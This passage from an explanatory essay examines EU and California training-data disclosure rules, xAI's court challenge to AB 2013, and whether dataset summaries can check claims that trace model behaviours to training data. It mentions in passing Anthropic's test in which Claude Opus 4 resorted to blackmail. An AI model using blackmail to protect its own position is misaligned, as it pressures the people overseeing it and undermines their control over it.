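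The most specific rule requires developers to list the top 10 per cent of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For a crawl of 15 million domains, the 10 per cent list would have 1.5 million names. Since a few large sites supply much of the text on the web, that list would probably cover most of the scraped text while leaving out 90 per cent of the sites.

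If a developer attributed a behaviour to a story on a large fiction site, a reader could check whether the site was on the list, but a match would show only that the developer took something from the site, not that it took that story. If the story came from a small blog, the blog's absence from the list would be almost no evidence that the story was missing from the corpus. The list also omits the amount of text from each domain, so nobody could use it to estimate how much of the corpus is science fiction.

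The duty to publish summaries has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models, including Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025 and is the model in Anthropic's blackmail test.

### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), it requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets that addresses twelve topics. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) says the main topics include the datasets' sources or owners, their scale, how the developer processed them, the dates of use, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material.

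California's law covers similar matters to the EU's rules but does not address listing domains. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law also does not expressly require a searchable list of works. An illustrator who reads a summary may learn a dataset's name and when the data was collected, but she would have to check elsewhere whether it includes her drawings.

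xAI sued in December 2025 to block California's training-data disclosure law. It argued that the disclosures would destroy its trade secrets and so take its property without compensation. It also argued that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* lists what the company wanted to keep secret, including the sources, sizes and types of its datasets.

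A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. He found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The free-speech argument came closer to succeeding. The judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on it, because consumer curiosity is generally not a strong enough reason to compel speech (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). But he did not think a win likely on the evidence so far.

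xAI appealed. California's attorney general replied that the law regulates only commercial speech, by requiring facts that help people choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The appeal court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, so the law remains in force.

### Testing two published descriptions

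Hattingh notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published summaries under AB 2013. For the model in the blackmail test, Anthropic had already briefly described the training data in its system card for Claude 4 (2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks. The sources were public information from the internet up to March 2025, private data from other companies, work by paid contractors, data from users who had agreed to its use, and synthetic data Anthropic made.

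This description is compatible with the claim that science fiction contributed to blackmail, but it would fit equally well if the cause were spy novels or office gossip. It could refute only a few claims, such as Anthropic naming a web page first published in June 2025 as a cause. The description is slightly more useful for checking whether the published evidence is complete. In the invented shutdown example from the first section, readers would learn from it that the developer had commissioned some of its data, and they could ask why none of that material was among the published documents.

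In the case of OpenAI's goblins, a summary that disclosed the use of synthetic data would support one step in the proposed feedback loop, that models' own answers entered later training. It would not show how many of those answers mentioned goblins.

Hugging Face has filled in the EU template for summarizing training data for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on about 11 trillion tokens. The main datasets are named and anyone can download them, which makes the summary far more useful for checking attribution claims. One of these datasets, The Stack v2, has permanent identifiers for its files. If someone claimed that a particular program had influenced SmolLM3, a reader could look for it there. To confirm that Hugging Face trained on that file, the reader would also need the filtering rules and dataset mixture, which the company has published separately.

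Using the same template, an open developer therefore produces a useful summary, while a developer with a private corpus produces a much weaker one. Neither summary contains queries, scores or retraining results, so neither can support a computation check or a causal check.

### Trade secrets and the replies to them

A trade secret is information that its owner has tried to keep secret and that has commercial value because competitors do not know it. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI described its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". The Supreme Court held in 1984 that a trade secret can be property, so xAI's argument has some legal basis.

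The main reply, which Hattingh made before the ruling, is that a company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule it uses, much as a food company can list its ingredients without giving the recipe. He adds that states often require disclosure as a condition of selling a product, but concedes that this argument is weaker for systems released before the law existed, because their developers can no longer choose to stay out of the market. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming other people's writing and personal data as its own secret.

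Evidence for attribution claims is more detailed than these summaries, so developers have a better case for keeping some of it secret. If a developer published a membership filter, for example, a competitor could run billions of public web pages through it, see which ones the developer had kept, and train a program to make the same choices. That program would be a fairly good copy of the developer's filtering method, which may have taken years of experiments to develop.

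Source labels can also reveal how much of a corpus comes from each source. If a developer published labels for 5 million randomly sampled documents, a competitor could estimate these shares almost exactly. For a source that supplies 20 per cent of the documents, the margin of error would be about 0.04 percentage points. With only 299 labels, it would be about 4.5 points, making the estimate much less useful.

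Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence for a particular claim. The top ten documents for 100 queries, with their scores, would reveal little about how a developer chose trillions of tokens, and sorted scores without labels would reveal even less. If some material would help competitors, the developer can show it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement without losing trade-secret protection.
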